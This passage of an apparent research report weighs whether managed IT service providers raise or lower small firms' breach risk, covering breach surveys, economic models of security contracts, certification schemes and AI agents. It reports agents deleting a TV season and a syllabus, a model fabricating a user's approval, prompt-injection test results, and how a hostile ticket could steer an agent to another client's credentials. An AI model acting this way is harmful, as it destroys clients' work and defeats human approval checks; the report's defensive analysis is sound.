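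Less technical users have had accidents too. An agent allegedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show, according to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent had access to the production server. The case closest to a small office may be that of a law professor who asked an agent to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

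Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits from a long list. Even a complete and accurate list would not show how often agents cause such damage, because nobody counts the tasks they finish without trouble.

### From a test to a deployed agent

Laboratory tests measure the share of attempts that succeed. An MSP would also need to know how many attempts to expect, and there is no good public figure for that. The example's figure of 200 hostile tickets a year is invented. A real MSP might receive five a year, or several thousand in the week after someone posts a hostile message that works online.

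The rate also doesn't measure how much damage a successful attack would do. The same model would get the same score whether it can only suggest a reply or has the technician's rights. In the first case an attack might embarrass the MSP, while in the second it could run a command on every client's computers.

Deployed agents may have weaker protection than the tested ones. Anthropic runs extra checks in many of its own products, including software that scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions. A vendor that builds a ticket agent on Anthropic's model may have to add such checks itself, and its customers cannot easily find out whether it has.

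Other differences favor the MSP. Attackers in a test can fail 199 times without consequences, but at a real support desk, a technician might notice a run of strange tickets and block the sender.

Tests of finished products would answer some of these questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week contest that Reflection is sponsoring with other AI companies, with prizes for entrants who mislead agent software already in use. A similar contest for the agents in MSPs' marketplaces would be more useful to a small firm than another model score.

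### Which safeguards have measured effects

Automatic checks have the best evidence. In the test with the new version of Shade, Anthropic's check for hidden instructions cut the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 percent. Safeguards also helped earlier models, reducing the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding test from 7.03 to 2.09 percent, according to VentureBeat. But for Claude Sonnet 5 without its step-by-step reasoning, the check lowered the rate only from 40.30 to 37.51 percent. Even with the check, the attacker still succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

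In a test of agents that use a web browser, Anthropic combined this check with one that blocks dangerous actions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64 percent of attempts without the safeguards and in none of 1,100 with them. This is an excellent result, but the attacks had been developed against an older model. The result also doesn't rule out the one-in-1,000 rate from the example, because an agent with that rate would get through 1,100 attempts without a failure about a third of the time if attempts were independent.

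Approval steps probably help too, judging by OpenHands, but much depends on how the vendor builds them and on whether technicians keep reading the requests. A successful injection can make the agent's summary of its plan look harmless, as it did in the competition, so the approval screen should show the actual command or change to the record. Fable 5.1 once made up a user's approval, so the technician's answer has to arrive by a route the agent cannot write to, such as a button in a separate program.

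None of these tests measured the effect of narrow permissions or separate credentials for each client. These controls limit what a mistake can affect, but they don't make an agent less likely to be fooled or to guess wrong, so they wouldn't improve a model's score.

Separate credentials for each client help only if the agent can't choose among them. A managed service provider with sixty clients could create a set of credentials for each and then give all of them to one agent, which picks the set that matches each ticket. An attacker could then write a ticket that instructs the agent to use another client's credentials. To prevent this, ordinary software outside the model would have to identify the client and give the agent only that client's credentials before it reads the ticket. The software would also have to identify the client by something harder to fake than the name in the ticket's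 signature.

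## How often small firms are breached through a provider

The cases so far don't show how likely a particular florist or dental clinic is to be attacked through an MSP or a software vendor. To estimate that, someone would need to know how many small firms use an MSP, how many breaches those firms suffer in a year, how many of the breaches began at the provider, and how often similar firms without an MSP are breached. Breach reports, government surveys and insurance claims each provide some of these figures, but they define "third party" differently.

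### Third parties in Verizon's data

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the US telecommunications company, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Third parties were involved in 48 percent of them, up from 30 percent a year earlier. The year before that, the share was 15 percent, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Among organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, the latest share is 55 percent, based on 7,152 breaches.

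This doesn't mean that more than half of small firms' breaches came through companies like their MSP, because Verizon counts three situations as third-party breaches:

- Attackers use a flaw in software or equipment that the victim bought from a vendor.
- Attackers steal the victim's data from a vendor that stores it.
- Attackers break into a vendor and use its connection or passwords to reach the victim's own systems.

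Someone who takes over an MSP's console fits the last description. But a clinic that forgot to update its own firewall could also count as a third-party victim, because another company made the firewall.

Such flaws may explain much of the 55 percent. Attackers got in through them in 26 percent of small organizations' breaches, and Verizon counts most such breaches as third-party. In health care, part of the third-party total came from a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large organizations use for finances and purchasing but a dental clinic wouldn't need. Verizon's figure doesn't separate MSPs from these other vendors.

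Verizon also sorts breaches by who caused them, and finds that business partners, including outsourced IT support, rarely cause them directly. But it counts a criminal who gets in through an MSP as an outsider, so this figure could make MSPs look safer than they are.

The small organizations in the data are also not typical of small firms. Many are not very small, and a company with 900 employees may well have its own security team. Outsiders caused practically all of their breaches, whereas insiders caused 19 percent of those in health care, often by mistake. Small firms surely make mistakes such as emailing files to the wrong person too, so the sample probably consists mostly of criminals' victims. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented. It also collected more data in bulk this year on ransomware and large extortion campaigns, which may explain some of the rise from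 30 to 48 percent.

Even a perfect count of this kind would not give a firm's risk. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading a share of breaches as the probability of having one. In the invented example of the sixty firms, hiring the MSP cut each firm's yearly risk from 5 percent to 3, and break-ins at the MSP accounted for 1 of those 3 percentage points. A third of the clients' breaches would then come through the MSP, even though the clients would have 40 percent fewer breaches overall. If the MSP got better at preventing ordinary break-ins, the share of remaining breaches that came through it would rise.

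### What British businesses report

A random survey avoids part of this problem because it includes firms that nobody attacked. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is based on interviews with 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025 and excludes sole traders. An external company handled cyber security for 44 percent of businesses with one to nine employees and 64 percent of those with 10 to 49. Many of these providers are probably MSPs because the firms are so small, but some may not be.

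Far fewer businesses check their suppliers. Among the smallest firms, 12 percent had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, as had 22 percent of the next size group. Even if all those reviews had covered a security provider, about three quarters of the smallest firms with a provider, and two thirds of the next group, had never formally reviewed theirs. Across all sizes, 11 percent of businesses required suppliers to hold any certificate or accreditation. This fits the claim that small firms cannot judge what they buy, although some may be able to judge and not bother.

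The survey is less useful on breaches. In the previous 12 months, 42 percent of the smallest businesses and 46 percent of the next size group noticed a breach or attack, but these figures include failed attempts. Most of the incidents were phishing emails, and the median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was zero. About 1 percent of businesses reported ransomware. The list of incident types has no category for attacks through a supplier, so an owner who got ransomware through an MSP would report it only as ransomware.

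CyberSmart (2026), which sells security services for small businesses, found that 75 percent of managed service providers (MSPs) had suffered at least one breach in the past year. It surveyed 350 MSP leaders in the UK and Ireland, according to Digitalisation World's *CyberSmart's 2026 MSP survey highlights third-party risk concerns* (2026).

The 75 percent figure doesn't measure the share of MSPs that exposed a client, since a thief who reads one MSP salesperson's email may never reach a client's computers. Some leaders may also have counted failed attempts. If so, 75 percent would not be unusual, since 69 percent of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the government survey.

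CyberSmart's survey also found that 43 percent of "MSPs and their customers" had incidents linked to suppliers. It is unclear who is included in that figure. If an MSP could answer yes because just one of its clients had an incident, an MSP with sixty clients would be far more likely to answer yes than one with five.

### What insurers' claims show

Insurers are better placed to count these breaches because they know how many firms they cover and have a financial reason to find out how each loss happened. But their published figures often group claims by what happened to the victim rather than by whose access the attacker used.

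Coalition insures more than 100,000 policyholders, and its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) attributes 58 percent of claims to hijacked business email and fraudulent money transfers. If a criminal used an MSP's administrator account to read a florist's email and then sent the florist's customers false bank details, the claim would probably be counted in this group, and the total would not show that the attack began at the MSP.

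The insurance broker Willis studied 5,500 claims from 95 countries and considered losses caused by third-party vendors, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). But a vendor can be a payroll service or a web host as well as an MSP, and the claims go back to January 2013, long before MSPs sold AI agents.

Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that attackers got in through remote access services in 87 percent of the 2025 ransomware claims handled by At-Bay, another insurer. Most of these attacks came through virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff reach the office network from home, rather than through tools like N-central and ScreenConnect. VPNs accounted for 73 percent of the ransomware intrusions where At-Bay identified the way in. One in three ransomware claims involved equipment made by SonicWall.

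The 87 percent figure doesn't show who looked after the equipment. In a twelve-person office, an MSP may have installed the VPN and promised to keep it updated, or the owner may have bought it years ago and forgotten about it. The first case would count against MSPs, and the second would count in favor of hiring one.

Claims also come only from firms with insurance. In the UK survey, 8 percent of the smallest businesses and 15 percent of the next-smallest group had a specific cyber policy, though more had some cover within a wider policy. Some organizations told interviewers that they needed a security certificate to get affordable insurance, so insured firms may be more careful than uninsured ones.

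| Source | Who is in the data | Period | Third parties or providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | More than 22,000 breaches; "small" means under 1,000 employees | November 2024 to October 2025 | Makers of flawed products, vendors storing data, vendors with access |
| DSIT and the Home Office | 2,112 UK businesses | August to December 2025 | Asks about security providers and supplier checks; no category for breaches through a supplier |
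| CyberSmart | 350 MSP leaders in the UK and Ireland | Year before the 2026 survey | Breaches of MSPs; incidents linked to suppliers or vendors |
| Coalition | Claims from more than 100,000 policyholders | 2025 | Headline figures group claims by type of event |
| Willis (Insurance Journal) | 5,500 claims | January 2013 to January 2026 | "Third-party vendors" |
| At-Bay (Help Net Security) | Ransomware claims | 2025 | Remote access services, whoever manages them |

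### Kaseya's victims as a share of all clients

The 2021 attack on Kaseya's customers hit about 1,500 businesses in one weekend. Kaseya said at the time that its customers managed between 800,000 and one million small businesses. On those figures, the attack reached fewer than one in 500 of them.

For comparison, about one in 100 UK businesses reported ransomware in the year covered by the government survey. The comparison is between different countries and years, and the UK figure includes failed attempts. Still, the best-known attack through an MSP tool may have added less to a typical client's risk that year than ordinary ransomware did.

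The one-in-500 average does not apply to every client. Kaseya had a reason to make the attack look small, and its total seems to include clients whose MSPs used servers that Kaseya hosted, which REvil did not attack. Clients of an MSP that ran its own server on the open internet faced a much higher risk, and Progressive Computing's clients were among those hit. The average is useful to an owner deciding whether to hire any MSP, but an owner whose MSP has an exposed server needs to know about that server.

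The average also covers only the Kaseya attack, while a client's yearly risk from having an MSP includes attacks on other tools and stolen passwords at individual MSPs. The next attack could also be larger than Kaseya if it reached the servers that a tool maker hosts for thousands of MSPs.

### Firms with and without an MSP

Comparing breach rates at firms with and without an MSP can mislead if it ignores firm size. In the UK survey, businesses with 50 to 249 employees are more likely than the smallest ones to have a security provider (70 percent against 44) and to report a breach or attack (65 percent against 42). Size is a better explanation for this pattern than providers causing breaches, because larger firms have more staff to receive phishing emails, more money to steal and more computers than an owner can look after.

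Firms that use an MSP differ from those that don't in more than size. A law office with confidential files has more reason to hire an MSP than a hairdresser does, and criminals have more reason to attack it. Some firms also hire an MSP because of a breach. If a bakery gets ransomware in March and hires an MSP in April, a survey in December will count it as a business with an MSP and a breach in the past year.

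Selection can also make MSPs look better than they are. Among UK businesses that recalled seeing government security guidance, 10 percent said they had hired an outside provider in response. Owners who take such guidance seriously might have had fewer breaches anyway.

An MSP may also find intrusions that an owner would have missed. DSIT and the Home Office suggest that small firms may report fewer attacks partly because they are worse at noticing them. A good MSP could therefore lead its clients to report more breaches while reducing the harm they suffer. Days of lost business or money stolen would be a better measure than the number of breaches reported.

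FF News reports that in At-Bay's claims, 60 percent of victims of the ransomware group Akira had a leading security product on their computers. The only victims that avoided full encryption also had people monitoring the product around the clock. This is consistent with the SimpleHelp case, in which clients of the same MSP fared differently depending on whether they had monitoring.

At-Bay's finding is about monitoring, which a firm can buy without an MSP and may not get in an MSP's basic contract. It also doesn't show how many monitored victims had everything encrypted anyway. But the figures could understate the benefit of monitoring, because firms where the monitoring staff stopped Akira before it did damage may never have made a claim.

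Figures on software updates are some indirect evidence in MSPs' favor. Verizon finds that a week after organizations detect flaws that attackers are known to exploit, 60 to 70 percent of those flaws typically remain unfixed. By comparison, more than 70 percent of the self-hosted N-central servers that Huntress checked in August 2026 had the emergency fix within about a day and a half. But that was one well-publicized emergency, and some technicians were much slower to update ScreenConnect. The N-central figure also measures how fast MSPs update their own consoles, not their clients' laptops.

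DSIT and the Home Office's researchers held 44 longer interviews with organizations from the survey, which help explain how an MSP might make a difference. Those with small teams valued having someone to watch their systems outside working hours, and some said their MSP had pushed them to test their defenses or seek certification. In the main survey, 27 percent of businesses named outside consultants or IT and security providers as a source of security advice, while 1 percent named the government's National Cyber Security Centre. Many small firms might get no security advice without their provider.

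The interviews also show how much small firms depend on these companies. The chief executive of one small business said the IT provider "has the final say in control".

Negotiators at Coalition Incident Response reduced ransom demands by an average of 65 percent. MSSP Alert gives this figure alongside a quoted argument that managed providers help clients recover from attacks, but the figure measures the negotiators' results and doesn't compare firms with and without an MSP.

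The evidence supports both the view that MSPs are a weak link and the view that they are a net protection, but it supports the first more strongly. The cases prove that attackers reach small firms through MSPs. MSPs plausibly prevent more harm than they cause, and the findings on monitoring suggest this, but none of these sources measures it.

### Counting breaches through MSPs and agents

The published totals in these datasets don't separate out breaches that began at an MSP or breaches that involved an AI agent. Most of the figures are for 2025, when perhaps one or two small firms in a hundred knew they were using an agent, so even a perfect count would have found few breaches involving agents.

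Later counts could also miss the role of agents in breaches. Suppose an email tricks the accounting practice's agent into changing a supplier's bank details, and a customer of the practice then pays a thief. An insurer would probably record this as a fraudulent transfer. The owner might report it in the UK survey as phishing or impersonation, or might never learn that the agent made the change.

Insurers could fix much of this by asking on the claim form whose access the attacker used and whether any software acted without a person's approval. They could also ask every applicant whether it has an MSP, which would let them calculate claim rates for firms with and without one. An insurer with 100,000 policyholders could then compare firms that hired an MSP this year with firms of the same size and trade that hired one a year later. Because both groups chose to hire an MSP, differences in their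 losses during the first year would be less likely to come from existing differences between firms that hire one and firms that don't.

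## What economic theory predicts

Nobody has measured whether MSPs prevent more harm than they cause. Economic theory can't answer that question, but it can show when a provider in an MSP's position has a reason to be careful and when it gains from being careless. Economists developed the arguments below for used cars, airlines and large companies' security contractors, so their usefulness here depends heavily on how well they fit an MSP and its clients.

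### Security that buyers cannot see

The owner of a used car knows whether it runs well, which a buyer can't tell. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, shows that this difference alone can drive good cars off the market. In a scaled-up version of Akerlof's example, suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. At $600, the average car on offer is worth $450 to a buyer, so again nobody buys. The same happens at every price, and no cars are sold even though every sale could have made both sides better off.

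MSPs haven't disappeared in this way, but the theory also allows for a market in which only the careless ones survive. Suppose careful service costs an MSP $120 per employee per month and careless service costs $100 (these figures are invented). A client would pay $150 for the first and $105 for the second if it could tell them apart. When half of all MSPs are careful, a client that can't tell them apart will pay the average, $127.50. Careful MSPs still make money, but each could make $20 more per employee by switching to careless service. Once three quarters of all MSPs are careless, clients will pay only about $116, and the remaining careful MSPs lose money.

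Akerlof points out that real markets have ways around this problem. Sellers offer guarantees, and a brand name lets customers retaliate by not buying again. This works less well for security than for hamburgers, because a client can go years without learning whether its MSP is careful. If a careless MSP's clients each have a 5 percent chance of a breach each year and a careful one's have a 3 percent chance, about 60 percent of the careless MSP's clients and 74 percent of the careful one's will get through ten years without a breach. The owner of a dental clinic can therefore learn very little about an MSP from a clean record.

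Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. *Information Security as a Credence Good*, by Ke, Hui and Yue, models a security provider that knows how much risk its clients face when the clients themselves don't. The provider is tempted to exaggerate the danger to low-risk clients and overcharge them. A cheap second opinion from a consultant prevents this, because a client who learns the truth can leave. But a second opinion stops working when the provider connects its clients' systems. Each extra client then adds to everyone's risk, so the provider would rather serve a few high-risk clients who pay more, and doesn't mind losing the others. An MSP that needs more clients would presumably still mind losing them.

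The main theoretical argument for certification is that clients can't see how careful an MSP is. In the invented market, a certificate that clients trusted would let a careful MSP charge up to $150. The certificate would have to test for the care that prevents breaches, and it would have to be too expensive for careless MSPs to get unless they became more careful. If they could get it by spending $5 per employee on paperwork, they all would, and clients would go back to paying the average. Evidence is needed to determine whether real certificates do better.

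### Protection when others can infect you

A client's precautions may also be worth less because of its neighbors. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening costs 185 and removes the danger from an airline's own bags, but not from bags that passengers transfer from the other airline. Without screening, an airline has a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own luggage and a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. These deliberately exaggerated figures give the first airline the following expected costs.

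| First airline's choice | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 185 | 285 |
| Doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening is cheaper for an airline than not screening if the other airline also screens. If the other doesn't, screening is slightly more expensive, because a bomb from the other airline might destroy the plane anyway. Both airlines can therefore end up not screening and paying 280 each, when they would have paid 185 each if both had screened.

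The problem is worse in computer networks, because a bomb explodes only once, while one infected computer can infect all the others. Let *p* be the chance that a firm is infected directly, *q* the chance that any one unprotected neighbor infects it, *L* the loss and *n* the number of firms. If no other firm has protection, protection is worth at most *pL*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1) to the firm. With the airlines' figures, that is 200 for a firm on its own, 180 with one unprotected neighbor, about 77 with nine and 0.40 with fifty-nine. A firm that will almost certainly catch the infection from a neighbor has little reason to pay for protection.

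The August 2026 attacks on ScreenConnect users partly fit this model, since an infected client's computer could infect the technician who looked after other clients. But the model assumes that protection stops only direct attacks. A backup that the MSP's tools can't reach helps wherever the ransomware came from, so it is more like a vaccine. Kunreuther and Heal note that people have more reason to get vaccinated when others don't. The theory therefore predicts that clients of a shared MSP will neglect password training, but it doesn't predict that they will neglect separate backups.

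The model also assumes that each firm decides for itself. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could instead require all its members to take precautions. An MSP can do the same for its clients, for example by turning on two-step login at all sixty in one afternoon. This is a good theoretical argument for MSPs, and it also applies when clients differ from each other. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to parties that are not identical, which fits an MSP's mix of florists and law firms better than a model of two identical airlines does.

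Making firms pay for the harm they pass on would also help. An airline that had to cover the other's losses would screen its luggage if screening cost less than 300. But it is hard to prove who caused the damage. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the bag that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. After one of the N-central break-ins, the logs that might have helped were gone.

### Sixty breaches in one week

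Sharing an MSP changes how losses are spread over the years, even if the average stays the same. In an invented example, sixty firms without an MSP each have an independent 5 percent yearly chance of a breach. With a shared MSP, each firm's own risk falls to 3 percent, but there is also a 2 percent yearly chance that someone breaks into the MSP and reaches all sixty. These figures are less favorable to the MSP than those in the example near the start of this report.

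| Invented figures, per year | Sixty separate firms | Sixty clients of one MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches | 3.0 | 2.96 |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Chance of ten or more breaches | Less than 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 50 |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year is from the average. For the separate firms, it is the square root of 60 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1.7. With the MSP, the expected number of breaches is 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 1.8, or about 3. In 49 years out of 50, the MSP's clients average 1.8 breaches, compared with 3 if they were on their own. Nearly all of the larger standard deviation with the MSP comes from the one year in 50 when there is a break-in at the MSP.

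This change matters little to an individual client, because the client's own risk is about 5 percent either way. It matters more to the MSP's eight technicians, who could have to restore sixty clients at once, and to an insurer that covers many of those clients.

If the clients were split among six MSPs with ten each, and the risks to those MSPs were independent, the standard deviation would fall to about 3.6. But if all six used the same remote management tool, a flaw in it could restore most of the correlation. Small MSPs may also be less able to afford good security.

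### Who benefits from the MSP's care

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each breach costs a client $100,000, and that the MSP could cut the risk of a break-in from 2 to 1 percent by paying $30,000 a year for someone to watch its console at night. Expected breaches would fall from 2.96 to 2.38 a year, saving the clients about $58,000. The saving is a little under $60,000 because a few of the sixty would have had a breach of their own that year anyway. The night watch is worth buying because it saves more than its $30,000 cost.

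But the MSP would pay the $30,000, and most of the benefit would go to its clients. If the contract caps the MSP's liability at $10,000 per client, a break-in that affects 60 clients costs it $600,000. Reducing the chance of that by one percentage point is worth $6,000 a year to the MSP, so it doesn't spend the $30,000.

This is the theoretical case for stronger liability. With a cap above $50,000 per client, the night watch would pay for itself. Without a cap, the MSP would owe $6 million after a break-in, but a firm with eight technicians probably doesn't have that much. If it would go bankrupt after paying $500,000, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth only $5,000 to it, even without a cap. Liability therefore works better for a mistake that harms one client than for a break-in that harms all of them, unless an insurer pays the claims and charges careless MSPs more.

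The clients could also pay for the night watch themselves. Each would gain, because the watch would cost a client $500 a year and save it about $970. But a florist can't see whether the MSP spent the extra $500 on the watch or on something else, and may reasonably refuse to pay. An assessor who checked would solve this problem, and the clients would still gain overall if the assessor charged up to about $28,000 a year.

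### When the client has to be careful too

Even an MSP that could pay for every loss should perhaps not have to, because security also depends on clients reporting stolen laptops, keeping passwords private and responding to warnings. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the US retailer Target, which lost more than 100 million customer records in 2013. Its security vendor had apparently detected the attack and alerted Target, which didn't act.

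People tend to take less care when someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Double moral hazard arises when provider and client must both take care and neither can fully observe whether the other does. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013) proves that the usual contract, in which the provider refunds some of a client's loss, can't solve this problem. If the refund is 70 percent, the provider has a reason to act as though the loss were 70 percent of its true size, and the client as though it were 30 percent. Raising the refund makes the provider more careful and the client less so.

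Hui, Ke and colleagues calculate how large this loss can be when an attacker needs to get past only one party, either the client or the MSP. For example, a client's weak password may be as useful to the attacker as a hole in the MSP's console. Under their assumptions about costs, the best possible refund is 50 percent. Each side then makes half the effort it should, and half the benefit of protection is lost.

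Lee and colleagues propose that when a client suffers a breach, the MSP should pay an amount equal to that client's loss to its other clients. In the sixty-firm example, if a breach cost the dental clinic $100,000, the MSP would pay the other fifty-nine clients $100,000 in total, or about $1,700 each. The clinic would bear its full loss and the MSP would pay the same amount, so both would have a full incentive to prevent the breach. In Lee and colleagues' proofs, this works with as few as two clients, although the payments change if one client's care also affects another's security.

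This contract would be hard to sell, because the clinic's owner would lose $100,000 and then see the MSP send money to a florist. Hui, Ke and colleagues looked at contracts from eight large providers, including IBM and Verizon, and found no such arrangement.

Paying the money to an outsider, such as a government fund, could give both sides the same incentives. Lee and colleagues find that a self-interested provider wouldn't offer a contract with this term, because the money would leave the group. A law could require the payment anyway, which is a theoretical argument for fines.

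Hui, Ke and colleagues propose a contract closer to ordinary business practice, in which the provider covers the whole loss only if the client has met a minimum standard of care. The client then does exactly the minimum, and the provider is careful because it expects to pay. If one client's breach can spread to others, the contract can set a higher minimum. It can also allow a margin for mistakes in checking what the client did. A contract that adjusts the payment to the client's exact level of care also works in theory, but it is less robust to such mistakes.

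Many of the contracts in their survey already have conditions like these, though most refund part of a monthly fee rather than covering the client's loss. Any cap on liability below the full loss weakens all these contracts, but it weakens the minimum-standard contract less than the one that pays other clients.

For a small firm such as a clinic, the weak point is establishing after a breach whether it met the minimum. The managed service provider (MSP) has the records and a reason to find that the clinic didn't. A large company's security department could dispute the MSP's account, but the clinic would need an independent investigator to do so.

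### When a security requirement backfires

Instead of relying on contracts, a government could require a certain level of security. Hui, Hui and Yue (2012), in *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement*, model this for a provider whose clients can harm each other through their shared connection. In their model, the requirement makes the provider work harder but also take on more clients. More firms then get professional protection, but they all face more risk from each other. If the requirement is high, society is worse off.

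A security requirement can lower each client's own chance of a breach, yet total risk per client can still rise if the MSP grows. In a hypothetical example, an MSP has sixty clients, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of being breached directly, and each breach has a 2 percent chance of spreading to any given other client. A client's total risk is then roughly 2 percent plus 59 × 0.02 × 2 percent, or about 4.4 percent. If a new requirement cuts the chance of a direct breach to 1.5 percent but the MSP grows to 120 clients, the total rises to about 5.1 percent.

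Hui, Hui and Yue also find that making the requirement verifiable may increase the losses, and they doubt that certification and audits of security providers are advisable. Akerlof's argument, by contrast, supports certification. In his market, a certificate informs buyers, who can still choose an MSP without one, whereas Hui, Hui and Yue study a minimum that everyone has to meet.

This result is also a reason to choose the contents of a standard carefully. Requiring MSPs to use separate credentials for each client would reduce the chance of a breach spreading. If that chance fell from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the total risk at the MSP with 120 clients would be about 2.4 percent, well below its original level.

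### Repeat business and reputation

Most of these models cover a single decision or contract period, and Hui, Ke and colleagues assume there is only one provider. Real clients pay every month and can leave for another MSP. This gives an MSP an incentive to be careful, which the models leave out. The strength of that incentive depends on how much business the MSP would lose after a break-in.

In the night-watch example, the MSP gains $6,000 a year from lower liability and needs another $24,000 a year to break even. Since the night watch prevents an average of one break-in per hundred years, each break-in would have to cost the MSP $2.4 million in lost profits, or $40,000 per client. If a client brings in $5,000 of profit a year, that is eight years' profit from every client. An MSP might lose that much if its clients usually stay for decades, but it would not if they usually leave after three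 years.

Reputation also works only if clients know who was at fault. Progressive Computing could fairly blame Kaseya for the 2021 attack, but a careless MSP could also blame its tool maker, and most clients couldn't check whether that was true.

MSPs have other reasons to be careful. Restoring sixty clients' computers takes weeks of work, much of it probably unpaid, and the owner of a small MSP may know many of its clients personally. But attackers can adapt, which the models' fixed probabilities don't capture. An MSP with more clients is a more rewarding target, so its risk of a break-in may rise as it grows.

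### What agents change

Agents make it harder for each party to observe how much care the others take. At the accounting practice, the MSP's care now includes reading the agent's permission list before accepting it, and the practice's includes keeping the review screen on, but neither can easily see whether the other does so. The agent's vendor and the model developer also affect the outcome. If the four split a loss equally, each has a reason to act as though the loss were a quarter of its true size.

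The MSP that sells an agent may also check the agent's logs for trouble. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) uses a model to show that a provider responsible for both preventing and detecting breaches has a strong reason to put little effort into detection. Giving the two jobs to different companies reduces this problem but creates others.

Agents can also spread harm faster, because one stolen secret or one well-written malicious email may work at many clients within minutes. In the sixty-firm example, suppose an agent raises the yearly chance from 2 to 3 percent that a single event hits all sixty firms. Expected breaches rise from 2.96 to about 3.5, and the standard deviation rises from 8.3 to about 10. If the extra risk comes from the agent's vendor, the MSP's overnight monitoring does nothing to prevent it.

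Agents could also improve matters. They can record everything they do, which would make the MSP's care easier to check if the client or an assessor could read the records. Agents could also make care cheaper. If an agent that costs $5,000 a year could watch the console at night as well as a person who costs $30,000, the MSP in the example would buy it even with liability capped at $10,000 per client.

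## Standards and certification

A dental clinic can't tell a careful MSP from a careless one, but an outside assessor might be able to. Several schemes offer such assessments for MSPs, their suppliers or AI agents. All are voluntary, although a large customer or an insurer may insist on one. The company that wants the certificate normally pays for the assessment.

### What the schemes check

| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses |
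|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service company's security and, optionally, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy | An accounting firm |
| ISO 27001 | How a company manages information security | An accredited certification body |
| ISO 42001 | How a company manages its use or development of AI | An accredited certification body |
| Cyber Essentials (UK) | Firewalls, secure settings, updates, user access and protection from malicious software | A licensed certification body |
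| GTIA Cybersecurity Trustmark | An IT provider's security, based on a widely used list called the CIS Controls | An assessor accredited by CREST, a security industry body |
| Unified Certification Standard 4.0 | An MSP's security, contracts, billing and finances | An audit firm that MSPAlliance has approved |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's security, safety, reliability and handling of data | An auditor, with technical tests of the agent |

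MSPAlliance's *Unified Certification Standard for Cloud and Managed Service Providers* (2026) describes two types of SOC 2. For Type 1, accountants check how a company has designed its controls at one point in time. For Type 2, they test how the controls worked over a period, so they might find that an MSP left a former technician's account open for three months. Both types result in a report that covers only the systems within the agreed scope, so the reader has to notice what is missing. MSPAlliance says the clients who ask for SOC 2 are often mid-size and large US firms. A small business such as a florist probably wouldn't ask for the report or know how to read it.

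The two ISO certificates cover a company's management processes. If the vendor of the accounting practice's agent held ISO 42001, the practice would know that the vendor has a procedure for assessing AI risks, but not whether the agent needs access to every mailbox.

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government backs, is the simplest of these schemes and costs a small firm a few hundred pounds. For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the firm's computers. Anyone can look up a certificate online.

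The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Its auditors test the agent itself, and the tests must be repeated at least every three months. AIUC-1 is the scheme most similar to Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests. But the certificate covers the vendor's product, so it can't show which permissions a technician accepted at a particular client, or whether the client's staff still review the agent's drafts.

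### Version 4.0 of the MSP industry's standard

MSPAlliance, an association for MSPs, created the Unified Certification Standard (UCS) in 2004. Version 4.0 took effect on July 1, 2026, but MSPAlliance didn't announce it until September 17. Several of its 72 requirements have little to do with computers. An MSP must have made a profit in at least six of the past twelve months or have enough funding to run for a year. Its largest client can't account for more than 20 percent of its managed services revenue, and its five largest can't account for more than half, so an MSP needs at least ten clients to pass.

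These financial rules make sense, because an MSP that goes bankrupt can't keep installing its clients' updates. The standard also requires a plan for handing a client over to another provider, which most security standards don't require.

MSPAlliance made small changes for AI, adding one requirement and extending another. It deliberately didn't write a separate chapter on AI. Named staff at the MSP must approve an AI provider before anyone uses it, then review it on a schedule. The MSP also needs a written framework for granting and revoking account permissions. The framework covers both people and agents, on the MSP's own systems and its clients'.

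At the accounting practice, these rules would have made the MSP record who approved the agent and review its access later. That would be better than a technician clicking "accept" and forgetting about it, but the same technician could still approve the agent with access to every mailbox and sign the record. The standard treats an agent as a supplier with an account, so an MSP can apparently pass without anyone testing whether a malicious email would mislead the agent.

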